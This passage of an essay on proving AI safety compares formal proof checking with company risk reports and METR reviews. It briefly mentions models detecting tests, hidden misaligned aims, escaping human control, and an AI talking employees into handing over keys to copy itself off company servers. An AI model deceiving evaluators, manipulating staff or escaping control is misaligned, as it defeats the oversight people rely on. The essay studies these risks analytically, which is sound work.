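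noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean can check whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what it should. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the people who verified Alpöge's proof used two independent tools to confirm that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, not an easier one. HeadTopics adds that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland tested whether the result could be used to prove another statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

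People could test a specification of safety in a similar way, by checking whether it ruled out poisoning, then starvation, then deception. But they would find only the gaps they thought to look for, and there is no agreed definition of safety to compare the specification with.

The Riemann hypothesis also needs no model of the physical world, because it is about numbers. A proof about a machine relies on such a model, so it establishes that the machine meets its specification only if the model is accurate. Suppose people are 99% sure that the model is accurate and 95% sure that the specification captures what they mean by safety. If these are independent, even a flawless proof can make them only about 94% sure that the machine is safe.

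### What present assurances depend on

No company can prove that its most capable AI is safe. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot test a model in every situation, so it runs a limited range of tests, monitors deployed models, and uses other AIs to try to provoke bad behaviour. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI adds that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

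Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case in terms of likelihood. For example, it claims that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden faults in their aims that affect their behaviour almost everywhere. The evidence is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment tests. The report also lists ways in which it could be wrong, for instance if the models have hidden abilities or if their behaviour changes suddenly as they become larger.

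METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

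METR's judgement applies to models with certain limits. Self-improvement would remove those limits, so the judgement is little guide to how safe the models would be afterwards. Self-improvement may already be starting. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating AI research was low for the models that Anthropic had in mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

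Hibbard thinks ethical properties of AI will be hard to prove, so he proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible. This is closer to what companies are trying to do, but they do not yet know how to make the estimate. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Good test results may only mean that training has taught a model to do well on the tests.

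Proofs and tests could still cover different parts of the problem. A company might prove that no program can copy an AI off its computers without keys from two employees. It would then need other evidence about whether the AI could talk those employees into handing over their keys.
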